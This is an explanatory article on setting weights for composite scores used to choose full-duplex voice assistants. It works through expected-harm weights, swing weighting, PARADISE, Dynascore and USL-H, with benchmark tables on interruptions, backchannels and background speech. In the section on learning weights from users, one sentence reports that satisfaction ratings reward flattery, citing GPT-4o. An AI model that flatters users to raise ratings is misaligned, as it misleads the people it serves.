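Minimum requirements come first, as in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a guide for UK government analysts. Removing systems that fail them keeps those systems' results from widening the scales in step 4.

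### Behaviour that an instruction can change

If one extra sentence in an assistant's instructions makes it ask more questions, the developer doesn't need to care how many it asks by default. Song and colleagues found that text models follow some instructions of this kind much better than others.

Turn-taking in voice systems is harder to change. *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six full-duplex systems on 912 cases covering five kinds of instruction. Some cases pair the same conversation with different instructions, such as "listen silently" in one and "interrupt if the user contradicts an earlier statement" in another. A program plays recorded user speech to the system, and a judge model uses a timed transcript to decide whether the system obeyed. The judge agreed with human labels on 88.9% of 180 cases.

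Tang and colleagues also ran the cases without the instruction, to see how often each system would have done the same thing anyway. The table shows how often four of the systems obeyed, in percent, with the change the instruction made in brackets.

| Instruction | Gemini Live | PersonaPlex | Fun-Audio-Chat | MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen silently | 72.4 (+3.5) | 66.7 (+5.8) | 90.7 (−2.2) | 59.6 (+10.6) |
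| Backchannel at certain cues | 50.0 (+42.5) | 5.8 (−2.5) | 0.0 (0.0) | 12.5 (+6.7) |
| Interrupt at certain cues | 5.8 (0.0) | 10.0 (+5.0) | 9.2 (+9.2) | 1.7 (−5.0) |
| Keep talking through an "mm-hmm" | 71.7 (+6.7) | 90.0 (+2.5) | 94.2 (0.0) | 97.5 (−0.8) |
| Respond when the user interrupts | 86.3 (+11.7) | 35.8 (+4.6) | 5.4 (−11.2) | 5.4 (+3.3) |

Only four of the 30 combinations across all six systems improved by a statistically significant amount. Fun-Audio-Chat responded to interruptions less often when instructed to respond to them.

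MiniCPM-o appears to follow instructions very well in the fourth row, but it rarely responded to real interruptions either. It keeps talking by default, which happens to match one of the instructions. A small change doesn't always mean that a system fails to follow instructions, since Fun-Audio-Chat already listened silently in 93% of cases without prompting. A better sign of control is that opposite instructions both work.

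The instructions themselves were clear enough for people to follow. Eleven participants listened to the conversations and chose what the system should do, and they were right in 89.6% of cases.

Turn-taking should therefore stay in the score for most voice systems, and developers should test each candidate with the instruction they plan to use. Without instructions, Gemini, PersonaPlex and Moshi each backchannelled correctly in about 8% of cases, so a developer who compared only the defaults would miss the large advantage Gemini has with the instruction. Even with the instruction, Gemini never backchannelled at the ends of clauses in a long explanation, though it did so every time the user checked for attention with a phrase like "you know?"

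Some needs can't be met with either instructions or weights. Tang and colleagues give the example of a tutor that should interrupt when a student gets a fact wrong. Gemini never did this in the cases that tested it, and Moshi, the best system on the interruption tests overall, scored 11.7%. Giving interruptions a large weight would only select the least bad of six unsuitable tutors. Newer systems may follow such instructions better, so it is worth repeating the test before each choice of system.

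### Choosing a direction and a common scale

Completing more tasks is better, and so is less waiting. For many applications, a moderate number of clarifying questions is best, because an assistant that asks none has to guess what the user means, and answering six is tiresome.

A value function can express all three preferences. It converts a metric into points, usually from 0 for the worst value of interest to 100 for the best. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends finding the function's shape by asking which metric value is halfway in desirability between the worst and the best, then repeating the question for each half. In the guide's example, a crisis service gains 50 points by raising its capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour, but only about 10 by raising it from 180 to 200.

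The guide describes functions that peak in the middle as rare, but they are probably more common for conversation. With these functions, averaging a metric before converting it to points can give the wrong score. Suppose a booking assistant earns 20 points for asking no questions, 100 for asking one and 80 for asking two. One system asks none in half of its conversations and two in the other half. It averages one question, so converting the average gives it 100. Converting each conversation first gives it 50, which is the right figure because the system never asked exactly one question, as the developer wanted it to.

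The developer also has to choose the ends of the scale. A local scale gives 0 to the worst system under comparison and 100 to the best. A global scale has fixed ends that don't depend on the candidates. If three systems reply after 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 seconds, a local scale gives them 100, 50 and 0, while a global scale from zero to five seconds gives them 84, 82 and 80. With a global scale, the developer can add a new model later without rescoring the others. Either kind works as long as the developer sets the weights to match its ends.

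### Weights from expected harm

The most direct way to set weights is to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose event *k* happens *n*ₖ times an hour, mishandling it costs *c*ₖ, and a system handles it correctly with probability *p*ₖ. The expected loss per hour is

*L* = Σ *n*ₖ*c*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) = Σ *n*ₖ*c*ₖ − Σ *n*ₖ*c*ₖ*p*ₖ

The first sum on the right is the same for every system, so the system with the smallest loss is the one with the largest Σ *n*ₖ*c*ₖ*p*ₖ. The weight on each *p*ₖ is therefore proportional to *n*ₖ*c*ₖ. To make the weights add up to 1, divide by the total:

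*w*ₖ = *n*ₖ*c*ₖ / Σ *n*ⱼ*c*ⱼ

Suppose we measure a kitchen assistant's errors by how many seconds the cook loses to each one. For instance, if the assistant wrongly stops while the cook is talking to a child, the cook loses ten seconds asking for the step again.

| Event | Times an hour | Seconds lost if mishandled | Weight | X correct | Y correct | X's loss | Y's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
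| The cook interrupts with a request | 12 | 10 | 30% | 95% | 70% | 6 s | 36 s |
| The cook says "uh-huh" | 20 | 5 | 25% | 60% | 80% | 40 s | 20 s |
| The cook talks to someone else | 18 | 10 | 45% | 40% | 75% | 108 s | 45 s |
| Total | | | 100% | 61.5% | 74.8% | 154 s | 101 s |

X is much better at giving way to requests, but Y wastes 53 fewer seconds an hour. The weighted scores in the bottom row give the same ranking.

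Reply speed can be included in the same sum. If the assistant answers 40 questions an hour, each extra second of delay per reply adds 40 seconds of waiting an hour. X would make up its deficit by answering about 1.3 seconds sooner than Y, provided the cook minds a second of waiting as much as a second of repeating a question.

The formula treats all mistakes of one kind as equally harmful, but the cook may give up on the assistant after the third wrong stop in a row. It also uses averages, so many small benefits can hide a rare disaster, which is another reason to apply minimum requirements first.

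### Finding the counts and costs

Logs from a small trial are the best source of counts. Recordings of people doing the same job are a fair substitute, but people may behave differently with a machine. For example, the casual chats in TurnBench contain more than 300 backchannels an hour, and few cooks will backchannel that often with a recipe assistant. The system can also affect the counts, since an assistant that gives long answers will get more interruptions. If the candidates' effects on the counts differ much, the developer should count events separately for each candidate.

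A plain average over a benchmark's test cases weights each kind of event by its number of cases, which is a poor guide to how often the event happens. About a third of the cases in INSTRUCT-FD test silent listening, partly because the benchmark reuses those conversations, so listening makes up about a third of the overall score. Gemini followed the instruction in 64.4% of all cases, but its average falls to 57.2% if the five instructions count equally.

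Errors can waste money, staff time or users' time. In *Testing the Testers*, Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues (2025) compare platforms that test voice agents by simulating callers. They estimate that a less accurate platform could wrongly flag up to 240 more conversations per 1,000 tests. At ten minutes per review, a company running 1,000 tests a day would spend up to 40 hours of staff time a day on these false alarms, or about $2,000 (roughly $8 each). They consider missed defects more serious but don't price them, so a buyer can't use their figures to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more defect.

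The costs should also include those that fall on users, and not only the company's own.

Developers often have to guess the counts and how serious each error is. Doubling every seriousness score leaves the weights unchanged, so the developer only has to guess how serious the errors are relative to one another. The developer can also work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the choice. In the kitchen example, Y is the better choice as long as the cook talks to someone else at least three times an hour, so a developer who doesn't know whether the true figure is 10 or 25 can still choose Y.

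Sometimes a ranking is enough. Suppose the developer knows only that mistakes during side conversations do the most harm per hour, followed by mistakes with requests and then with "uh-huh". Three extreme sets of weights fit that order:

| Weights on side talk, requests and "uh-huh" | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| All on side talk | 40% | 75% |
| Half each on side talk and requests | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| A third each | 65% | 75% |

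Every other set of weights in that order is a mixture of these three, so Y wins with all of them. If the winner differs among the three, the developer can use surrogate weights, which a formula produces from the ranking. One common formula averages all the weights that fit the order, which gives 61%, 28% and 11% for three metrics. Danielson's *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* surveys this and similar approaches. Surrogate weights are reasonable when the developer has only a ranking, but they add no information about the application.

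### Weights as exchange rates

In the kitchen example, weights of 45% for side conversations and 30% for requests mean that gaining one percentage point on side conversations is worth losing 1.5 points on requests. If the developer would refuse that trade, the weights are wrong.

When nobody can calculate the costs, people can judge such trades using swing weighting. The developer imagines a system with the worst available value on every metric and decides which metric to raise to its best available value first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The developer scores the other swings relative to it, so a swing worth half as much gets 50. Each metric's points are then divided by the total to give its weight as a percentage.

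With full information, the answers would match the expected-harm calculation. On a local scale, the weight for each event is *n*ₖ*c*ₖ multiplied by the gap between the best and worst *p*ₖ. In the kitchen, the swings are 63 seconds for side conversations, 30 for requests and 20 for "uh-huh", which scale to 100, 48 and 32 points.

The result can be very different if you ask how important each metric is. Suppose a bank is choosing between two voice agents. A recognizes 98.9% of account numbers correctly and replies after 0.6 seconds. B recognizes 99.1% correctly and replies after 2.6 seconds. The bank's manager says accuracy deserves 80% of the weight and speed 20%. On a local scale, B then scores 80 points and A scores 20.

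However, over 1,000 calls, each with one account number and eight replies, B makes two fewer mistakes but adds 16,000 seconds of waiting. If correcting a mistake takes five minutes, B's accuracy saves only 600 seconds. The swing weights are about 4% for accuracy and 96% for speed, so A is much better. B would be the right choice only if a mistake were worse for a customer than about two hours of waiting, as it might be if money went to a stranger's account.

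The manager was right that accuracy matters more than speed in general. But these two agents hardly differ in accuracy, and a rating of importance doesn't reflect that. Parnell and Trainor (2009) say that many analysts who don't know the theory make the mistake of setting weights by importance alone.

Swing weighting reduces, but does not eliminate, people's tendency to adjust their weights too little when the range of a metric changes. Monat (2009) reviews experiments on this tendency in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, including a 1995 study by Fischer. On an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is full adjustment, Fischer found 0.12 for ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when people stated trade-offs directly.

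An index of 0.62 can still lead to a bad choice. In Monat's example, three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100, and the buyer puts 70% of the weight on price. The cheapest car is the worst or joint worst in every other respect. With local scales and no adjustment, it still beats the best car 7.0 to 3.0. With full adjustment, it loses 1.8 to 8.2. With the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swing weighting, it wins 5.1 to 4.9.

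Monat recommends global scales with ordinary importance ratings, because people find it hard to think about local ranges. This helps if the ends of the scale match what people imagine when they rate importance. A manager who imagines accuracy falling to 50% will give it too much weight on a scale that runs from 95% to 100%. It is safer to calculate the weights from counts and costs where possible, and to ask about specific trade-offs where it isn't.

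### Learning weights from users

Satisfaction ratings can supply weights without anyone having to price a mistake. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed scoring a spoken dialogue system as

performance = *α*N(*κ*) − Σ *w*ᵢN(*c*ᵢ)

where *κ* measures success at the task, corrected for chance, and each *c*ᵢ is a cost such as the number of turns. N converts a value into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average, so that seconds and turns are on the same scale. Users rate their satisfaction after each conversation, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings.

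Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with two train-timetable systems and invented data for 16 callers. System A asks callers to confirm each detail, while system B mentions the details in its next question and relies on callers to correct any mistakes. A succeeds more often (its average *κ* is 0.83, and B's is 0.66), but it needs 27 utterances per call to repair misunderstandings, compared with 10 for B. The regression gives a weight of 0.40 to success and 0.78 to repairs. Overall, B scores 0.44 and A scores −0.44, although with so few callers the difference could be due to chance.

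The regression drops the total number of utterances because it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs. The remaining weights still work for predicting these callers' satisfaction, but they would not penalize a later system that rarely needed repairs and talked at great length. A developer who reuses the weights therefore has to check that utterances and repairs still rise and fall together in the new system.

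Walker and colleagues warn against applying the weights to other systems or tasks without testing them. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), later tests on real systems gave mixed results. Weights from one system predicted satisfaction much better for a train-timetable service than for a voice-dialling service. The method also failed to distinguish between groups of users, so it could produce compromise weights that suit neither patient nor hurried callers. Satisfaction ratings also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

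The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers by then used PARADISE mainly as a baseline for newer methods. PARADISE's central idea is still a useful check on expected-harm weights. If a developer thinks side conversations matter most but users' ratings hardly change when the assistant mishandles them, the developer has probably overestimated the harm.

### Starting from a default

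Another approach is to publish default weights and let each user change them. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) did this for language models that classified text or answered questions. Its Dynascore combines performance, usually accuracy, with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness.

The Dynascore converts every metric into points of performance. It ranks the models by performance and, for each adjacent pair, divides the difference in another metric, such as memory, by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate. If it is half a gigabyte per point, saving one gigabyte is worth two points. By default, performance then gets half of the total weight and the other metrics share the rest equally.

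Ma and colleagues rejected z-scores because extreme values distort them. On one task, the language model T5 was right about twice as often as a program that always gave the most common answer, but T5 used so much memory that its average z-score was lower than the program's.

The Dynascore has a similar weakness. On the same task, T5 and a model called ALBERT differed by 0.13 points of performance and 8.4 gigabytes of memory, a ratio of 65 gigabytes per point. The average exchange rate across all seven models is about 12 gigabytes per point, but it would be about 1.4 without that pair, so this near tie in performance makes memory count for roughly an eighth as much. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on how small a difference in performance they include.

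The exchange rate also reflects the models people have built, which may have little to do with what a user wants. Ma and colleagues present it as a starting point, and changing the weights affects the ranking. In their example for classifying opinions, T5 ranks third by default. When a user moves weight to speed and memory, FastText, a much smaller model, replaces it in third place.

Default weights are most useful to someone who will change them. An interface that showed each weight as a trade-off would make it easier to notice a default that doesn't fit the application. For a voice system, it could show that the default weights treat one second of added delay as equal to two points of accuracy.

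### Weights that experts assert

Many composite scores use weights that their creators simply chose. Andrés and colleagues, for example, rate simulated callers on following the test scenario (weighted 0.4), sounding human (0.3) and staying in character (0.3). They say this weighting "reflects industry priorities", especially those of developers, but give no survey or cost estimate to support it.

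Evalion, the company that employs three of the paper's five authors, scored 61.3, ahead of Coval with 48.9 and Cekura with 43.0. Evalion led on all three qualities, so it would come first with any weights. A sceptical buyer should therefore examine the choice of qualities and test scenarios rather than the weights. Andrés and colleagues also report the unweighted averages, which give the same order. Other publishers of asserted weights could easily report them too.

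A more elaborate method can make asserted weights look more objective than they are. *Evaluating Quality of Chatbots and Intelligent Conversational Agents* (Radziwill and Benton, 2017) proposes the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare qualities two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, on a scale up to 9. The weights are then calculated from these ratings, which are still people's judgments.

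In their example, which compares an old and a new version of a chatbot, detecting the user's meaning gets 47.7% of the weight, although the versions differ on it by only about four percentage points. Passing customers to a human when necessary gets 4.0%, although the new version raised the success rate from 80% to 100%. Like the bank manager's ratings, these importance ratings don't account for the range.

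The calculation puts the old version ahead by 66.2% to 33.8%, but it wrongly scores the old version higher on handling unexpected input and on transfers to humans. The new version did better on both in the data. Swapping those two results puts the new version ahead by 50.9% to 49.1%. Readers can find this error because Radziwill and Benton published their intermediate figures.

### When adding is wrong

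Minimum requirements handle the failures that nothing can offset. But a weighted sum can also be wrong for ordinary metrics, when how much one matters depends on the score on another. To spot this, the Government Analysis Function suggests listening for the phrase "it depends". If a developer can't say how much a fast reply is worth without knowing whether it's correct, speed and correctness shouldn't go into the sum separately.

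USL-H, an early configurable metric for chatbots, deals with this by multiplying some of the scores. Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, designed it so that a reply earns credit for a desirable extra, such as being specific or empathetic, only if it makes sense. The formula is

score = *α*₁*U* + *α*₂*S* + *α*₃*SL*

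where *U* is how understandable the reply is, *S* is how well it makes sense in context, and *L* is the extra quality. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. A developer can replace specificity with empathy without changing the rest.

Suppose the three weights are equal and a user says that dinner is ready. "Okay" is understandable and sensible but not specific. "The 9:40 train to Leeds has a buffet car" is understandable and specific but makes no sense here. A plain average gives both replies 0.67. USL-H also gives "Okay" 0.67 but gives the reply about the train 0.33, because it counts specificity only when a reply is sensible.

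The small models that Phy and colleagues used to score each quality are outdated, but the multiplication is still useful. Its drawback, which they found in early tests, is that a wrong score for a basic quality removes the credit for everything that depends on it. Their original formula also multiplied the second and third terms by *U*, and they removed that factor for this reason.

In an expected-harm calculation, the developer can avoid the problem by defining the events so that each reply falls into only one category, which lets the harm values be added correctly. For example, the developer can assign one harm value to a correct reply that comes late and another to a wrong reply at any speed, instead of adding a score for speed to a score for correctness.

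## One table of results, four applications, four winners

The results table of Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 is useful for trying out weights because it gives each system four separate rates and no total. Lin and colleagues expect a system to respond to interruptions but carry on through backchannels, remarks to someone else and background speech, and each rate is how often it did so for one of these four kinds of event. They used 200 interruptions and about 100 clips of each of the other three kinds, all synthetic.

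The five systems date from 2024 and 2025 and are included to illustrate the method. Their figures are not a sound basis for choosing a system today.

| Rate of expected behaviour | GPT-4o Realtime | Freeze-Omni | Gemini | Nova Sonic | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Backchannel | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Talking to others | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
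| Background speech | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Excluding Moshi, the systems' ranking on interruptions is the exact reverse of their ranking on backchannels and background speech. Lu and colleagues describe two strategies behind this pattern. Response-first systems react quickly but mistake other sounds for interruptions, while floor-holding systems keep talking through those sounds but are slow to stop when a user interrupts.

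### Four sets of weights

The weights in this table are illustrative and are in the same order as the rates above. A developer with a real product would derive the weights from the number of events and the harm of mishandling each one.

| Application | Weights | GPT-4o | Freeze-Omni | Gemini | Nova Sonic | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call from a quiet room | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | **0.772** | 0.728 | 0.390 | 0.314 | 0.456 |
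| Car with an occasional passenger | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.622 | **0.634** | 0.453 | 0.454 | 0.382 |
| Quiet family table | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0 | 0.316 | 0.446 | **0.786** | 0.710 | 0.270 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 each | 0.385 | 0.505 | 0.638 | **0.775** | 0.205 |

The winning scores come from these sums:

- **Quiet room, GPT-4o:** 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.702 + 0.070 = 0.772
- **Car, Freeze-Omni:** 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.1 × (0.80 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.504 + 0.130 = 0.634
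- **Family table, Gemini:** 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.099 + 0.093 + 0.594 = 0.786
- **Equal weights, Nova Sonic:** (0.24 + 0.98 + 0.90 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.775

The weight of 0.9 in the quiet room looks extreme. If callers interrupt as often as they say "uh-huh", it means that a missed interruption does nine times as much harm as a mishandled "uh-huh". But GPT-4o doesn't need weights that lopsided. With weight *w* on interruptions and the rest on backchannels, it draws level with Freeze-Omni when

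0.78*w* + 0.70(1 − *w*) = 0.72*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 0.625. GPT-4o is therefore the better choice whenever missed interruptions do at least 1.7 times as much harm in total as mishandled backchannels.

The result for the car is much closer. Freeze-Omni leads by 0.012, which could easily be chance with so few clips.

The result for the family table depends on the table being quiet. In the benchmark, "talking to others" means the user's own voice, made 8 decibels quieter and slightly muffled as if the user had turned away. "Background speech" is a different person's voice, quieter still. If the user asks a child to pass the salt and the child answers, the answer is closer to background speech, which Gemini handles badly. Moving 0.10 of the weight from talking to others to background speech puts Nova Sonic ahead. Nova Sonic is probably the better choice for a family that talks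 at dinner, even though Gemini is slightly better when the user talks to someone else.

Equal weights favour systems that keep talking, because that is the right behaviour in three of the four situations, all except interruptions. Nova Sonic wins with equal weights although it responded to fewer than a quarter of interruptions. If interruptions got half the weight and the other three situations shared the rest, its lead would shrink to 0.02, with Freeze-Omni second. If a benchmark split background speech into television and radio, equal weights would even more strongly favour systems that never stop for other speakers.

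### Where the winner changes

Suppose interruptions have weight *w* and the other three situations share the rest equally. If *I* is a system's rate on interruptions and *A* is its average on the other three, then

score = *wI* + (1 − *w*)*A* = *A* + *w*(*I* − *A*)

| System | *A* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Sonic | 0.953 | 0.953 − 0.713*w* |
| Gemini | 0.740 | 0.740 − 0.410*w* |
| Freeze-Omni | 0.433 | 0.433 + 0.287*w* |
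| GPT-4o | 0.253 | 0.253 + 0.527*w* |
| Moshi | 0.107 | 0.107 + 0.393*w* |

Nova Sonic and Freeze-Omni tie when

0.953 − 0.713*w* = 0.433 + 0.287*w*, so 0.520 = 1.000*w* and *w* = 0.52.

Freeze-Omni and GPT-4o tie when

0.433 + 0.287*w* = 0.253 + 0.527*w*, so 0.180 = 0.240*w* and *w* = 0.75.

Nova Sonic therefore leads when the weight on interruptions is below 0.52, Freeze-Omni from 0.52 to 0.75, and GPT-4o above 0.75. A developer who is sure that interruptions cause 55% to 70% of the harm can choose Freeze-Omni without settling on an exact weight.

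Gemini never leads here. When it overtakes Nova Sonic at about 0.70, Freeze-Omni is already well ahead of both. So an interface with a single slider from "steady" to "responsive" would never recommend Gemini, even though it is the best of the five for a user who often turns away to talk to someone. This happens because the slider gives talking to others and background speech the same weight, while Gemini's results on the two are very different.

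### Why no weights put Moshi first

Freeze-Omni dominates Moshi on these four rates. With weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, its lead is

0.22*a* + 0.74*b* + 0.06*c* + 0.18*d*

The weights add up to 1, so the lead is always at least 0.06. The other four systems each win one of the applications above, so none of them is dominated.

Whether one system dominates another depends on which figures are compared. Freeze-Omni treated 58% of the remarks meant for someone else and 63% of the background speech as requests, and answered them. Moshi did so for 20% and 21%, so a developer whose main worry is an assistant that joins in other people's conversations would prefer it to Freeze-Omni. But Moshi rarely went back to what it was saying, and the judge model labelled most of its reactions "unknown", a category for silence and irrelevant speech. Nova Sonic beats Moshi either way, and wrongly answered in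 10% and 1% of cases.

### Adding latency

Lin and colleagues also report the average stop and response latencies, in seconds, for each situation. Shorter latencies are better, except that a system should be slow to stop in the three situations where it is meant to keep talking.

| Situation | Latency | GPT-4o | Freeze-Omni | Gemini | Nova Sonic | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Stop | 0.23 | 1.42 | 2.20 | 2.25 | 1.16 |
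| | Response | 1.50 | 1.35 | 2.62 | 2.75 | 1.47 |
| Backchannel | Stop | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| | Response | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.45 | 1.45 | 3.00 |
| Talking to others | Stop | 0.18 | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 0.87 |
| | Response | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.78 | 2.04 | 2.38 |
| Background speech | Stop | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| | Response | 1.26 | 1.60 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 1.62 |

A developer could deduct a fixed amount from each system's score for every second it talks over an interruption and every second the user then waits. These two latencies add up to 1.73 seconds for GPT-4o and 2.77 for Freeze-Omni, a difference of 1.04 seconds. In the car application, Freeze-Omni's lead of 0.012 disappears if the deduction is more than 0.012 / 1.04, or about 0.012, per second. A second of delay probably matters more than that to a driver correcting a destination, so GPT-4o wins this application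 as well.

GPT-4o stays first for the quiet room whatever the penalty per second, since it has the lowest total. The other two results are less sensitive to the penalty than the result for the car. Nova Sonic stays first with equal weights until the penalty reaches about 0.12 per second, and Gemini stays first for the family table until it reaches about 0.15. At those penalties, one second would matter as much as 12 or 15 percentage points of correct behaviour.

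Some of this penalty counts the same failure twice, because Gemini and Nova Sonic ignored more than half of the interruptions, and a system that ignores an interruption takes a long time to stop. For backchannels, latency adds new information, because the judge model reads only a transcript, which doesn't show gaps. GPT-4o gets credit for resuming after 70% of backchannels, but its average stop latency there is 0.21 seconds and its average response latency is 1.32 seconds. Many users would hear the assistant stop at "uh-huh", go quiet and start again.

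Moshi beats Freeze-Omni on only one of the eight latencies, the time it takes to stop after an interruption, but this means Freeze-Omni no longer dominates it. Moshi still can't come first in a weighted sum, though comparing systems two at a time wouldn't show this. A blend of three parts Freeze-Omni's results and one part GPT-4o's would respond to 73.5% of interruptions, stop after 1.12 seconds, and resume after 19.3% of remarks to others. Moshi's figures are 50%, 1.16 seconds and 19%. The blend is also better on the other nine rates and latencies, so it outscores Moshi whatever the weights. Its score always lies between those of Freeze-Omni and GPT-4o, so at least one of them must also beat Moshi.

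The argument depends on each extra second being equally bad, so it fails if the developer sets pass marks. For example, if a system had to stop within 1.3 seconds and resume after at least 10% of remarks addressed to other people, only Moshi would pass of the five systems.

Newer systems can also have low latency but handle interruptions and backchannels poorly. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stops 0.75 seconds after an interruption begins and replies 0.64 seconds after it ends, about twice as fast as Freeze-Omni on both. However, it responds to only 42% of interruptions and resumes after only 24% of backchannels.

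### Choosing a setting for one model

The same calculation can be used to choose between versions of one model. Chang and colleagues trained five versions of their converted Qwen3-Omni, each taking in a different amount of audio at a time. The last column shows the FD-Score, calculated from their formula, which averages the success rates for turn-taking and interruptions after reducing each to account for delay.

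| Audio chunk | Pauses left alone | Reply latency | FD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 21.3% | 0.52 s | 68.1 |
| 160 ms | 19.0% | 0.54 s | 67.2 |
| 320 ms | 25.5% | 0.71 s | 60.9 |
| 640 ms | 55.1% | 1.01 s | 50.5 |
| 1,040 ms | 61.6% | 1.38 s | 42.6 |

Suppose a user pauses once for every reply they want, and would wait *s* seconds to avoid one interrupted pause. The cost per reply is then

cost = latency + *s* × share of pauses interrupted

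For the 80 ms version this is 0.521 + 0.787*s*, and for the 640 ms version it is 1.01 + 0.449*s*. These are equal at *s* = 1.4, and the 640 ms and 1,040 ms versions are equal at *s* = 5.7. The 80 ms version is therefore best for someone who would wait less than 1.4 seconds, the 640 ms version from 1.4 to 5.7 seconds, and the 1,040 ms version above that. The 160 ms and 320 ms versions are never best. When we compared only the 80 ms and 1,040 ms versions, they were equal at about two seconds, but the 640 ms version is better than both at that point.

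Someone dictating a letter might pause five times for each reply. Both limits then fall to a fifth of their previous values, so the 640 ms version becomes the best choice at 0.3 seconds and the 1,040 ms version at 1.1 seconds.

The FD-Score gives pauses no weight, so the 80 ms version ranks first for every application. On the results Chang and colleagues report, Moshi would score 51.0, higher than the two versions that handle pauses best, even though it talked over every pause in the test.

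Longer chunks don't always help with pauses. Chang and colleagues also converted a smaller model, LLaMA-Omni 2, which waited through 74.5% of pauses with 100 ms chunks and 70.8% with 800 ms chunks, while its reply latency rose from 0.75 to 1.45 seconds. The longer chunks did improve its replies after interruptions, from 3.33 to 4.03 out of 5, so a developer might still want them unless they care only about pauses and speed.

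Each chunk length needs its own training run, which took about half a day on two to four processors. *AdaptDuplex* (Zhou, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that needs no retraining. The model chooses between listening and speaking about once or twice a second, and a developer can bias that choice while the model is running. Shifting the bias from listening to speaking raised the rate of correct responses to interruptions from 0.76 to 0.81 and cut response latency from 0.42 to 0.33 seconds, but it lowered the scores for backchannels, talking to others and background speech. A developer could use the metric weights to choose a setting, and could change it when a passenger gets into the car.

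### Whether the trade-off persists in 2026

Current systems have raised the rates a great deal, but most of them still find it hard to give way to the user and ignore everyone else. The online retailer JD.com tested its own Joy-Duplex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Live in *JoyAI-Talker* (2026). Kim (2026), in *DiffuPlex*, tested a faster version of a model based on PersonaPlex. Li and Chu (2026), in *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics*, trained a small text model to take turns by using recordings of human phone calls. These are the rates of expected behaviour on Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, with the other systems from Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues:

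| System | Interruption | Backchannel | Talking to others | Background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni with a voice detector | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| DiffuPlex-SPEAK | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Joy-Duplex | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| AdaptDuplex | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Li and Chu's model | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
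| Chen and colleagues' model | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The comparison is rough because Kim used a newer judge model than Lin and colleagues did, and Zhou and colleagues gave half credit when a system expressed uncertainty about background speech or a remark addressed to someone else.

The first row shows the trade-off most clearly. Qwen3-Omni is a half-duplex model, and the detector cuts it off whenever a voice is detected. It therefore responds to almost every interruption, but it also stops for almost all other speech.

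Joy-Duplex comes closest to avoiding this trade-off. Each time it hears a complete phrase, it decides whether the phrase was a request to the system and replies only if it was. It dominates Gemini 3.1 Live, as well as GPT-4o and Freeze-Omni from the older table. It still misses some interruptions, which *JoyAI-Talker* attributes to this filter's caution.

With the same four sets of weights, the best scores are now:

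| Application | Older winner | Joy-Duplex | DiffuPlex-SPEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call from a quiet room | 0.772 (GPT-4o) | 0.888 | **0.955** |
| Car with an occasional passenger | 0.634 (Freeze-Omni) | **0.869** | 0.832 |
| Quiet family table | 0.786 (Gemini) | **0.792** | 0.583 |
| Equal weights | 0.775 (Nova Sonic) | **0.853** | 0.640 |

Joy-Duplex and DiffuPlex-SPEAK are now the only winners across the four applications. If the three other situations have equal weight, Joy-Duplex beats DiffuPlex-SPEAK until interruptions have about 80% of the total weight. Most developers could therefore choose between them without working out precise weights.

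Backchannel scores no longer help separate the leading systems. Joy-Duplex, Gemini 3.1 Live and DiffuPlex-SPEAK all score between 0.91 and 0.96, and Nvidia's model in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) scores 0.93. The systems differ most on talking to others and background speech, so those weights need the most care.

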